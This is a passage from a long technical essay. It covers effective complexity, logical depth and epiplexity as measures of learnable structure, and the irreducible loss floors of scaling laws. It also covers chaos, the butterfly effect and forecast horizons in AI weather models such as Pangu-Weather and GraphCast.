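For the automaton with misread cells, S can be the set of all records that the rule could produce from any starting row, with about 1% of the cells misread. Specifying this set takes 8 bits for the rule plus a fixed program. The starting row and the errors, which together take 312 bits, only identify one record in the set. A random starting row therefore counts as randomness, and the sophistication of the record is at most the length of the rule and the fixed program.

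Effective complexity, introduced by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, uses a probability distribution E instead of a set. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) define it formally in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. They consider only distributions for which the string x is typical and K(E) + H(E), the complexity of the distribution plus its entropy, is close to K(x). The effective complexity is the smallest K(E) among them. They prove that it is at most about log₂ n for a random string of n bits, or about 20 bits for a million coin tosses, apart from smaller terms. They also prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length, but nobody can identify one with certainty because Chaitin's limit applies here too.

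Both measures have a weakness when applied to a library. The distribution of all texts that physics could have produced, on any planet, might have a short description, and the actual library might be typical of it. The whole English language would then count as randomness. Gell-Mann and Lloyd recognized the general problem, and *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes their warning: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" They therefore let the observer add conditions. A linguist could require every text in the distribution to be in English, which would raise the library's effective complexity. *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes that effective complexity is subjective for this reason.

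Under suitable conditions, the results match intuition fairly well. According to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019), things that come from easily specified processes are simple, whether those processes are deterministic or random. Complex things require both deterministic processes and many historical accidents.

Bennett's measure, logical depth, is about time instead. It is the number of steps a computer needs to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible:

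Depth_z(x) = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + z}

T(p) is the running time of program p, and z is the number of extra bits allowed. A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses are both shallow, because a program can just print them. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. An old rock may be shallow if a computer can quickly simulate how it aged. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a short process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one.

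Ay and colleagues prove that, for most strings, an effective complexity above a threshold of roughly log₂ n implies a depth far greater than the number of steps in the history of the Earth. Together with the slow growth law, this makes it very unlikely that any real library exceeds the threshold unless the observer adds conditions. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) criticises effective complexity because a highly organised object can score low if its organisation comes from a long computation.

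### Where physics is simpler than people

The claim that physics is simple and people are complex is strongest when it refers to the length of the laws that describe them. Hutter's ten pages cover every known physical process, while no known description of English that short predicts text as well as a large language model.

It doesn't hold for complete records. If each of the 74 million numbers in an ERA5 state held only one unpredictable bit, that state would need as many bits as about 150 of the library's books. A forecasting model gets much of this information from the current state, which it receives as input. The relevant quantity is then conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the next state given the current one. For the automaton without errors, this is at most the 8 bits of the rule plus the length of a fixed program. Text still has high conditional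 complexity, since even a reader who has finished nine chapters of a novel can't work out the tenth.

The comparison favours physics only if the input contains the full state, and ERA5 leaves out everything smaller than its grid. A short law can also be hard to find. Chibbaro and Vulpiani discuss searching past records for a state that resembles the present one. With six variables and an accuracy of about one part in a hundred, this method needs on the order of 10¹² observations, even if the system is deterministic. They conclude that data are seldom enough for complex systems without some theory, which in machine learning would be an inductive bias.

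Genomes are physical data, but in this respect they resemble libraries more than orbits. Bennett describes much of their content as "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different. He estimates that two cells from opposite ends of an animal share at least a hundred million bits of information because both carry the same accidents. A model can't derive these accidents from a short law, so it has to learn them from sequences, just as a language model has to learn spelling from text. Genomes and books are probably both deep. It is less clear whether weather is. Bennett asked whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot contains any evidence of its long history or is no different in kind from the spot of a century ago, and he left the question open.

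## What a learner with limited computing power can extract

The cellular automaton in the previous section has a short description given its starting row, whichever 8-bit rule it follows, but some rules are much harder for neural networks to learn than others. When Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the row 48 steps ahead, the networks learned rule 15 quickly, improved slowly on rule 54 and made no progress on rule 30. Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same in all three cases because it doesn't limit how long a program may run or how hard it may be to find.

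### Where program length misleads

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a secret seed into a much longer string. If the generator is secure, no fast test can distinguish its output from coin tosses. A million bits generated from a 256-bit seed have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, yet a network given only the output can do no better than guess the next bit. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

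Kolmogorov complexity can also understate how much there is to learn. Running a program f on a string x can't raise the complexity by more than about the length of f:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, so by this inequality the finished network contains very little information, even though it has tens of millions of weights and plays better than any person.

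A time limit on the shortest program doesn't solve the problem, because pseudorandom generators are both short and fast. Finzi and colleagues instead look for one program that predicts well on average over everything the source might produce. Such a program can't have the seed of one particular string built in.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Their definition uses the same two-part code as the library calculation: the length of a model plus the length of the data given the model. Let X be a dataset drawn from the source, and let T be the number of computing steps allowed. The candidates are all programs P that can, within T steps, give the probability of any dataset and also generate one. The best of them is

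P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over datasets from the source. The two parts of this shortest total are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to a learner with budget T. S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure such a learner can extract.

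A regularity that takes 1,000 bits to describe belongs in the best program only if it saves more than 1,000 bits on the data. Coin tosses have no regularity that saves bits, so the program stays short and the entropy is high. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, a tiny program removes almost all the uncertainty, so program length and entropy are both low. Epiplexity is high only when the data contain many regularities that each save more bits than they take to describe. It usually grows with the size of the dataset, because a rare pattern has more chances to save bits in a larger one.

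Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also prove that sources with unlimited epiplexity exist if certain cryptographic functions exist, but the proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length. Evidence that real data contains large amounts of structure therefore has to come from measurement.

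### Measuring structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the team restricted the search to neural networks. The loss curve gives a better estimate of what a network has learned than the size of its stored weights does:

S ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

Here Z_i is the i-th piece of training data, P_i is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final model. The sum is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays level. The region between the two lines is a triangle with an area of one million bits. If the same fall takes 10,000 tokens, the area is 10,000 bits. If the loss never falls, the area is zero.

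The idea is that the final model saves these bits because it has stored the corresponding structure. This reasoning is a heuristic because the calculation subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. A badly tuned network might also learn slowly and produce a large area. To reduce that risk, the team varied model size, training length and other settings to find the shortest total code for each budget.

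*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rigorous alternative. A student model proposes training examples, and a teacher model, usually one that trains on real data, selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the untrained student and the list of selections can repeat the training and get the same final student, so the list fully describes it. Each selection takes about D(teacher‖student) bits to record, which is close to zero when the two models make similar predictions.

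Qiu and colleagues report that language models with the most efficient balance of size and training data can be encoded in about one bit per weight. At that rate, the model of pre-1914 English would take about 7 billion bits, rather than the 116 billion in the library calculation. In Finzi and colleagues' experiments, the loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two gave similar rankings of datasets.

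### Three rules of the same length

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 steps shift the row by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 gave nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, as a pseudorandom generator would. Rule 54 gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

Difficulty also depends on the direction of prediction. With only eight steps of rule 30, transformers reached the lowest possible loss when they predicted the final row from the first, but not when they predicted the first row from the final one. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity have no such asymmetry, apart from small terms, because the total information in two strings is the same whichever comes first.

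### How a shortage of computing power adds structure

Rule 54 produces small patterns, called gliders, that move along the row and collide. A predictor with enough computing power can ignore the gliders and apply the 8-bit rule over and over. A predictor without enough can save time by recognising the gliders and learning how they move and what happens when they collide, but it then needs a longer program.

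Finzi and colleagues tested this with 64 steps of rule 54. Some transformers predicted the final row directly. Others first wrote out intermediate rows at regular intervals, in up to 16 stages. At small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the 16-stage models gave the shorter code, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped abruptly. Models with two, four or eight stages never had an advantage.

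The team interprets the drop as a switch from knowledge of gliders to the simple rule. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from code lengths rather than from what the networks represent internally. The 16-stage models also had the intermediate rows in their training data, so the experiment doesn't show that computing power alone leads a network to that rule. Weather models that forecast six hours at a time split up the task similarly, though six hours of weather results from an enormous number of small interactions.

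The paper's formal definition of emergence compares two learners, one with much more computing power. A process is emergent if their epiplexities differ by at most a fixed amount for one step, but for many steps the weaker learner's exceeds the stronger one's by an amount that grows without limit. Finzi and colleagues suspect that Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, meets this definition, but they haven't proved it. They expect the drop seen with rule 54 to be rare in natural data, because simulating the atmosphere or human society from basic physics is so far out of reach that more computing power should normally reveal more structure.

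This complicates step 3 of the escape argument, in which a predictor learns the regularities of its source. The regularities that help a learner with limited computing power may be shortcuts that aren't part of the rule that generated the data.

The Lorenz equations, a chaotic three-variable model of convection, magnify small errors by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time. The team trained a language model to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times ahead, with each variable recorded in 10 bits. By then the system has produced about 43 bits of new uncertainty, more than the 30 bits that describe the starting state. The model's loss was almost the same whether or not it received the starting state, but it still learned roughly how often the system visits each region of its attractor.

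### Inferences that the data generator never made

A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the culprit's name from the preceding text has to work in the opposite direction. Finzi and colleagues, who take this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, built two artificial tasks with the same reversal.

In the harder task, a program applied four steps of rule 30 to a random row of 32 cells. The model received the starting row with up to five cells hidden and had to predict the result. With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with trying every possible row and discarding those that conflict with the output so far. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells,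 although the program only ran the rule forwards and hid some of the input.

The other task used random sequences of eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before. The model received the table of probabilities with the entries for some symbols missing. To predict well, it had to use the given entries and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both, and epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was. The generator had the full table, so it never estimated anything. The authors conclude that a predictor can contain structure that was absent from the process that generated its data.

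### Text, chess and images

The team then compared three real datasets: web pages from OpenWebText, games from the chess site Lichess, and small images from CIFAR-5M. They split the text and chess games into characters and turned each image into a sequence of 1,024 greyscale pixels. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets. The images had the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random at that budget, mostly because exact pixel values are hard to predict.

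The paper gives the amount of data used as one billion tokens in the chart's caption, but five billion in the main text and the description of the experiments. The larger figure fits the compute budget better. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and evaluation takes two. For the largest model, with 160 million weights, five billion tokens would therefore need about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and one billion would need 1.3 × 10¹⁸.

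For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls with the number of weights N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the other constants are fitted separately for each kind of data. With unlimited computation, the area under the loss curve for a dataset of D tokens approaches

S = β/(1−β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

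A small β means that the loss keeps falling for a long time, which gives a large area. The paper's chart uses a budget of 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Putting the paper's constants into the formula gives these upper limits for a trillion tokens:

| Data | Extractable structure | Apparently random content |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion bits | 2.7 trillion bits |
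| Images as a 32 × 32 grid of codes | 14 billion bits | 4.8 trillion bits |
| Images as a 16 × 16 grid of codes | 14 billion bits | 6.1 trillion bits |
| Video as 16 × 16 codes per frame | 7.5 billion bits | 1.7 trillion bits |
| Images as 32 × 32 raw pixels | 5 billion bits | 3.3 trillion bits |

A separate network first compresses the images into codes, as in the video experiment by Henighan and colleagues. Using these codes nearly triples the estimated structure of a 32 × 32 grid, probably because the model can concentrate on larger features instead of individual pixels. Video has less structure per token than images with the same grid, which the team attributes to the similarity of successive frames.

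These figures are extrapolations. The video curve was fitted to roughly 100 hours of data, while a trillion video tokens would be about 36,000 hours at 30 frames a second. Tokens also differ between rows, from a piece of a word to a single colour value. Qiu and colleagues later used their rigorous code to show that text has far more learnable structure than image data with higher entropy, so the ordering doesn't depend on the loss-curve estimate alone.

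The ordering is weak evidence about physical data in general, because none of the datasets contains weather, genomes or orbits. Even the CIFAR-5M images are samples from a generative model trained on small photographs, rather than direct records of the world.

### Budget, encoding and usefulness

A dataset's epiplexity can rise or fall with the learner's compute budget, as Rule 54 shows, and it changes with the encoding, as the image codes show. It also depends on the choice of architecture, because the experiments use transformers in place of all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be too small to reverse large differences between datasets.

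Even the order of the same data can matter. The team trained one set of models on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and another with the position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but raised the epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both sets solved chess puzzles with similar accuracy, but the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

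A dataset with more structure to learn isn't always more useful. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) makes this point about markets, where a model may learn a real pattern that is worth less than the cost of trading on it. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) compares two constructed datasets. Dataset A had elaborate background patterns and few clues to the later task, while dataset B had simpler patterns and many clues. A score for learned structure ranked A first in all three runs. But in two of them, B led to higher accuracy on test data with altered backgrounds, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and in the third the two were almost level. Li's score is based on the lowest loss reached, which is closer to time-bounded entropy than to epiplexity, so the result is a warning about general scores of this kind and doesn't directly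 test the loss-curve area.

In August 2026, a group that included some of the original team described the link between epiplexity and generalization as "largely untested". In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven other tasks (0.88), but five data points are weak evidence. They also used estimated gains in epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for an earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection.

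That method relies on an approximation. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither standard estimate gives a signal that takes little compute and that a network can optimise directly on each batch of data. The follow-up tests used text and artificial sequences, so they do not show whether high epiplexity in a weather record or a genome would make a model more widely capable.

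## How noise and chaos limit prediction

A learner with more computing power can find structure in data that looked random to a weaker one, but some of the data stays unpredictable for every learner. Researchers estimate how much by training models of different sizes and fitting a scaling law to their losses. The simplest version is

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computation, and x₀ and α are constants. The second term shrinks towards zero as x grows. The floor, L∞, is the irreducible loss, the error that remains with unlimited data and model size. It equals the entropy of the source given the model's input. Measurement noise raises the floor. Chaos also raises it by magnifying small errors in the input, and this effect grows with the length of the forecast.

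### Fitted floors for images and video

In 2020, Henighan and colleagues fitted this law to transformers trained on about 100 million web photographs, which they stored either as raw pixels, with one token for each colour value, or as a grid of compressed codes. This table gives their floors, converted to bits:

| Version of the photograph | Floor per token | Tokens | Floor per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
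| 8 × 8 pixels | 4.5 bits | 192 | 860 bits |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 3.8 bits | 768 | 2,900 bits |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3.2 bits | 3,072 | 9,800 bits |
| 64 × 64 pixels as 16 × 16 codes | 5.8 bits | 256 | 1,500 bits |
| 64 × 64 pixels as 32 × 32 codes | 4.4 bits | 1,024 | 4,500 bits |

At higher resolutions, neighbouring pixels are more alike, so each token is easier to predict, but a picture contains more tokens. The coarser grid of codes reduces a 64 × 64 picture to 1,500 bits, fewer than the raw 16 × 16 version, because the compression discards detail before the main model starts training. A fitted floor therefore applies only to one way of storing a photograph.

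For a model with a billion weights, the fitted formula gives a loss about 5.5 bits per picture above the floor at 8 × 8 pixels, and about 510 bits above it at 32 × 32. For video, the floor is about 1.5 bits per token, or roughly 370 bits per frame. That is a quarter of the floor for single pictures encoded the same way, because most frames closely resemble the one before.

### The cost of recording noise

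Suppose a thermometer has random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 °C. Even a model that knew the true temperature exactly couldn't predict these errors. If the dataset rounds each reading to the nearest multiple of w, the lowest possible loss per reading is approximately

H ≈ ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − log₂ w

The lowest achievable loss is 4.4 bits with readings to the nearest 0.1 °C and 7.7 bits with readings to the nearest 0.01 °C. The extra digit adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, almost all of it noise. A model with a loss of 5 bits on the first dataset is 0.6 bits above its floor, while one with a loss of 8 bits on the second is only 0.3 bits above. The second model is therefore the better predictor relative to what is possible, but comparing the losses directly would favor the first.

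Squared error avoids the problem of rounding, but its floor still depends on the units. The thermometer's floor is 0.25 in squared degrees Celsius and 0.81 in squared degrees Fahrenheit. Weather models commonly divide each variable by its standard deviation before training, as Subramanian and colleagues did. The same thermometer error then gives a floor of 0.0025 where the temperature's standard deviation is 10 °C and 0.25 where it is 1 °C.

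In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) used the first part of the formula to interpret an error floor for biological data. He hid 15% of the gene activity measurements in each of 200,000 human cells and trained networks of six sizes to restore them. The fitted curve for squared error levelled off at 1.444, which converts to 2.3 bits per hidden gene.

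That conversion assumes that errors are equally large for every gene, but in the largest network the error at the 90th percentile of genes was ten times that at the 10th. The figure also depends on how Kendiukhov scaled the measurements, and he warns that it isn't a universal biological constant. The results also don't prove that biology set the limit, since his network with 101 million weights did slightly worse than the one with 19 million.

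### Why fitted floors are uncertain

Estimating a scaling law's floor means extrapolating to models that nobody has trained, and several different values may fit the same results. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to networks that sort jets, the narrow sprays of particles from a collision, into 210 classes. The best fit has a floor of practically zero, but other fitting methods and subsets of the results give values up to about 0.2 and describe the data almost equally well. The true floor must be above zero because some jets from different classes look the same.

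The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares two published scaling laws on language models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla law gives a floor well above zero, while the Farseer law gives one close to zero.

The loss also levels off early for models trained on particle jets. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on about 180 million jets recorded at the Large Hadron Collider. Each particle in a jet was one token from a vocabulary of 32,768, so guessing at random would give a loss of 15 bits per token. They call the difference between this loss and the floor that the loss approaches the "learnable window", and found that it was far smaller than for language. Even fairly small models came close to the apparent floor.

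When Amram and colleagues varied the amount of data, their fit put the loss floor above the loss that one of their models had already reached. This is impossible, so they set the floor at the lowest observed loss instead. They suggest that the loss on jets may level off early because the radiation that forms jets is random, because most jets in the dataset have few distinctive features, or because predicting the particles one by one in order of momentum doesn't match how a jet forms.

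The floor on prediction error also depends on how much context the model receives. In text, the entropy of the next token falls as the number of preceding tokens, n, grows. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, found that the excess entropy above the long-context limit falls roughly as n^−γ. They estimated γ at 0.325 for a set of short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles, so doubling the context removes about 20% of the excess in the stories and 17% in the articles. A longer history can help predict physical data in the same way, and chaos determines how quickly knowledge of the present state becomes less useful for prediction.

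### Lyapunov exponents and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart at an exponential rate. If they start a small distance δ apart, their distance after time t is on average about

δ(t) ≈ δ e^(λt)

The constant λ is the leading Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of very small errors. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

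T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day, and the starting error is 1% of the largest error we can tolerate. The prediction horizon is then 13.3 days, and each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends it by only 6.6 days.

The same calculation can be done in bits. If the initial error is 1% of the tolerated error, the measurement has log₂ 100, or about 6.64, bits of precision to spare. If errors double every two days, the forecast loses half a bit a day and reaches the tolerated error after about 13.3 days. In a system with many variables, the daily loss includes a contribution from every direction in which errors grow.

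Chaos can have little effect on a model's training loss. In this example, errors grow by only 9% over a six-hour step but 32-fold over ten days. A loss close to its floor in six-hour prediction is therefore a poor guide to the forecast horizon.

The two-week limit on weather forecasts originally came from a calculation of this kind. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled in five days. At that rate, a forecast stays within the tolerated error for two weeks if its starting error is about a seventh of that size.

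### The butterfly effect

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a more severe limit. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from storm systems thousands of kilometres across to gusts of a few metres, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. An error in forecasting a gust soon causes an error in forecasting a cloud, which eventually affects the forecast of the storm system. If errors grow fast enough in the smallest motions, the forecast horizon stays finite however accurate the starting measurements are. Many researchers reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this spread of errors across scales, although popular accounts use it for any chaotic system.

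A geometric series shows why the prediction horizon is finite. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features 1,000 km across to features twice that size. In the type of turbulence Lorenz considered, each halving of the size multiplies the time by about 0.63, so the step from 500 km to 1,000 km takes 3.1 days and the one from 250 km to 500 km takes 2. An error that starts in features 31 km across takes six steps and 12.7 days to reach the 2,000 km scale. One that starts in features of almost no size needs far more steps but takes only 13.5 days. Perfect measurements at every scale would therefore extend the forecast by less than a day compared with measurements down to 31 km. These numbers are only illustrative, but any multiplier below one gives a finite total.

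Researchers disagree about how close forecasts are to the real limit. Vonich and Hakim cite criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model omitted processes that matter for atmospheric predictability, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged. In one newer experiment with physics-based models, reducing the starting error tenfold extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies, errors stopped growing after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

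### AI weather models without the butterfly effect

In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather, a forecasting model from Huawei, has the butterfly effect. They started several forecasts from almost the same state and measured how quickly the forecasts spread apart. In a physics-based model, shrinking the initial differences makes them grow faster at first, so shrinking them further brings little benefit. In Pangu-Weather, the differences grew exponentially but without this acceleration. Their 2026 follow-up found the same in models with very different designs, including some that generate random samples of future weather and a hybrid that solves physical equations. It also traced some apparent butterfly effects to rounding errors on graphics processors, which shrank or vanished when the same models ran on ordinary processors.

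In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a transformer based on Pangu-Weather using the ERA5 reanalysis, and compared its ensembles with those of ICON, a physics-based model that the German Weather Service uses. When they reduced the initial differences between ensemble members to a thousandth of their original size, the differences in ICON grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the transformer, small differences grew at about the same rate as large ones.

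The transformer is still chaotic, because nearby states separate exponentially. It behaves like the three-variable Lorenz equations, which have only one scale of motion. In such a model, the formula for T applies without an upper limit, so a better starting state should keep extending the forecast. It remains unknown whether the extended forecast would match the real atmosphere.

### Predicting the past

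The team trained a second network on the same ERA5 data to predict the state of the atmosphere 24 hours earlier, and repeated the step to reach further back. They measured skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, for a pressure pattern about 5.5 km above the ground. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. It stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days with the forward network and 6.5 days with the backward one.

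Predicting the past, which the paper calls backcasting, should be nearly impossible for a system with friction and mixing. These processes erase differences between states, so running the equations backwards magnifies small errors. The Lorenz equations, for example, have three Lyapunov exponents, approximately 0.91, 0 and −14.57. The negative exponent is the rate at which some differences shrink. Reversing time changes the signs, so errors then grow at a rate of 14.57, about sixteen times as fast as they do forwards. If the starting error is one millionth of the tolerated error, the prediction horizon is 15.2 time units forwards and 0.95 backwards.

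Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a network estimates which earlier state best fits the current one, rather than solving the reversed equations. It learns to do this only from states that occurred. The large errors that ruin a reversed simulation lead to states that never occur in the atmosphere, so the training data doesn't contain those states.

The dataset also lacks the small scales where friction acts most strongly, so its weather is closer to reversible than real weather. The shorter horizon for the past indicates that it is still not fully reversible. The difference between the two horizons was largest in the tropics, as the team expected, because more irreversible heating and mixing take place there. Networks trained on a simplified climate model showed an even larger difference, so the result doesn't come from the way ERA5 combines a weather model with observations.

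### Coarse-graining as a common cause

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that coarse-graining, which leaves fine detail out of the training data, explains the missing butterfly effect, the ability to predict the past, and much of the accuracy of AI forecasts. In the real atmosphere, errors grow fastest in small motions and spread from there to large ones. A network trained without the small motions can still learn their average effect on the large ones, and its forecasts contain no small-scale errors that could grow.

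They tested this on Lorenz 96, the simulated system of 8 slow and 256 fast variables, for which complete data are available. They trained 12 networks of the same design, half to predict forwards and half backwards. Some networks received only the slow variables and others all 264, and the interval between states was one, five or ten solver steps.

With only the slow variables and the longest interval, the networks behaved like AI weather models. They forecast accurately, reconstructed the past and had no butterfly effect. With all the variables and the shortest interval, errors grew rapidly in much the same way as in the simulation, and backward prediction failed. The forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times worse. The team measured how fast tiny errors grew in the slow variables. In the table, one time unit stands for about five days of weather:

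| System | Growth rate per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, shortest interval | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables, shortest interval | 3.1 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables, longest interval | 2.8 | 30 hours |

Leaving out the fast variables slowed error growth much more than lengthening the interval did. All the networks had the same design and used squared error, so the experiment is also evidence against the idea that this loss removes the butterfly effect by rewarding blurred, average forecasts.

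Slower error growth may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. In the paper's single-step results, the forward networks given all the variables made errors in the slow variables six to seven times as large as those of the networks given only the slow variables, at every interval. An ideal network couldn't do worse with more information because it could ignore the extra inputs. The complete data must therefore have been harder for these networks to learn, and their poor forecasts reflect that difficulty as well as the chaos in the system.

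Pangu-Weather, a full-sized weather model, consists of four separate networks that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously without retraining it. Small differences between forecasts grew faster as the step became shorter. With one-hour steps, the growth started at small scales and spread to larger ones, as it does in physics-based models. The useful forecast horizon also fell, from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

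Here too, part of the decline may come from the networks' own errors. Each step adds error, and the one-hour network takes 48 steps to reach its horizon, while the 24-hour network takes about nine to reach a much longer one. The one-hour network also becomes unstable near the poles and produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. The paper acknowledges these instabilities and calls the growth "butterfly-like" rather than the real butterfly effect, because even hourly ERA5 data lack most small motions.

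Coarse-graining also connects chaos with noise. When a dataset leaves out fast motions, their influence on the rest becomes partly random given the data available to the model. This can raise the minimum error for a single step while slowing the growth of errors over many steps. It can also make the past easier to predict. A steady process in which a quantity drifts back to its average while random pushes disturb it has the same statistics in both directions, so its past is exactly as predictable as its future. Without the random pushes, running the equation backwards would send the quantity towards infinity.

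The result helps explain why about 40 years of ERA5 weather data have been enough for useful forecasts. Lorenz doubted that anyone could forecast from past records alone, and a later estimate put the records required at 10³⁰ years. That estimate, like the one Chibbaro and Vulpiani discuss, was for forecasting by finding a past state that closely matches the present one. Networks instead learn a smooth rule for how one state leads to the next, and in coarse data that rule is less sensitive to small errors.

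### Skill beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim claim that the atmosphere is predictable for much longer than two weeks. They used a small version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, with a one-degree grid. For each date in 2020, they ran a forecast from ERA5, compared it with what ERA5 recorded over the following days, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

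For 732 starting times, this reduced the error on day 10 by an average of 86% (range 77% to 91%). For 61 of those times, they used higher numerical precision and matched the following 32 days. These forecasts had about the same error on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5. Correlation with the actual pattern stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33. The forecasts contained roughly as much variation as real weather for most variables, so blurring doesn't explain the result. Twelve cases that used a NASA reanalysis instead of ERA5 showed similar improvements.

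The method requires knowledge of the future, so it can't produce a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof. They argue that if some starting state leads to an accurate 30-day forecast of the real atmosphere, the simplest explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least that long and that small-scale errors affect it only weakly.

The search may instead have found starting states that compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same states to Pangu-Weather, whose forecasts improved by 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They attribute the difference partly to technical mismatches, since Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two optimised states that GraphCast uses, but conclude that the changes corrected both the analysis and GraphCast's errors. Some of the corrections look physical, because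 on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding only this average correction to every starting state reduced the error by 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

Chaos makes such states extremely hard to find in advance. In GraphCast, small errors shrink at first, then double about once a day. At that rate, by the formula for T, a 27.5-day forecast would require a starting error of about five billionths of the tolerated error.

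*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) interprets the result as a difference between parts of the atmosphere. Like the earlier calculation in bits, it divides the information in the starting state by the rate at which chaos destroys it, but only for selected patterns. Large planetary waves lose information slowly, so they can remain predictable after the full state is not. On this reading, two weeks is a limit on forecasting the full state. GraphCast's coarse grid fits that interpretation, and Vonich and Hakim apply their conclusions only to large weather systems.

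### Limits of the source, the measurements and the model

How to extend a forecast depends on whether the model, the measurements or the source limits it. More training data, a larger network or better training can overcome limits in the model, but only better or more complete inputs can overcome limits in the measurements. Limits in the source would remain even with perfect inputs and an ideal model. The loss curve levels off in much the same way in all three cases.

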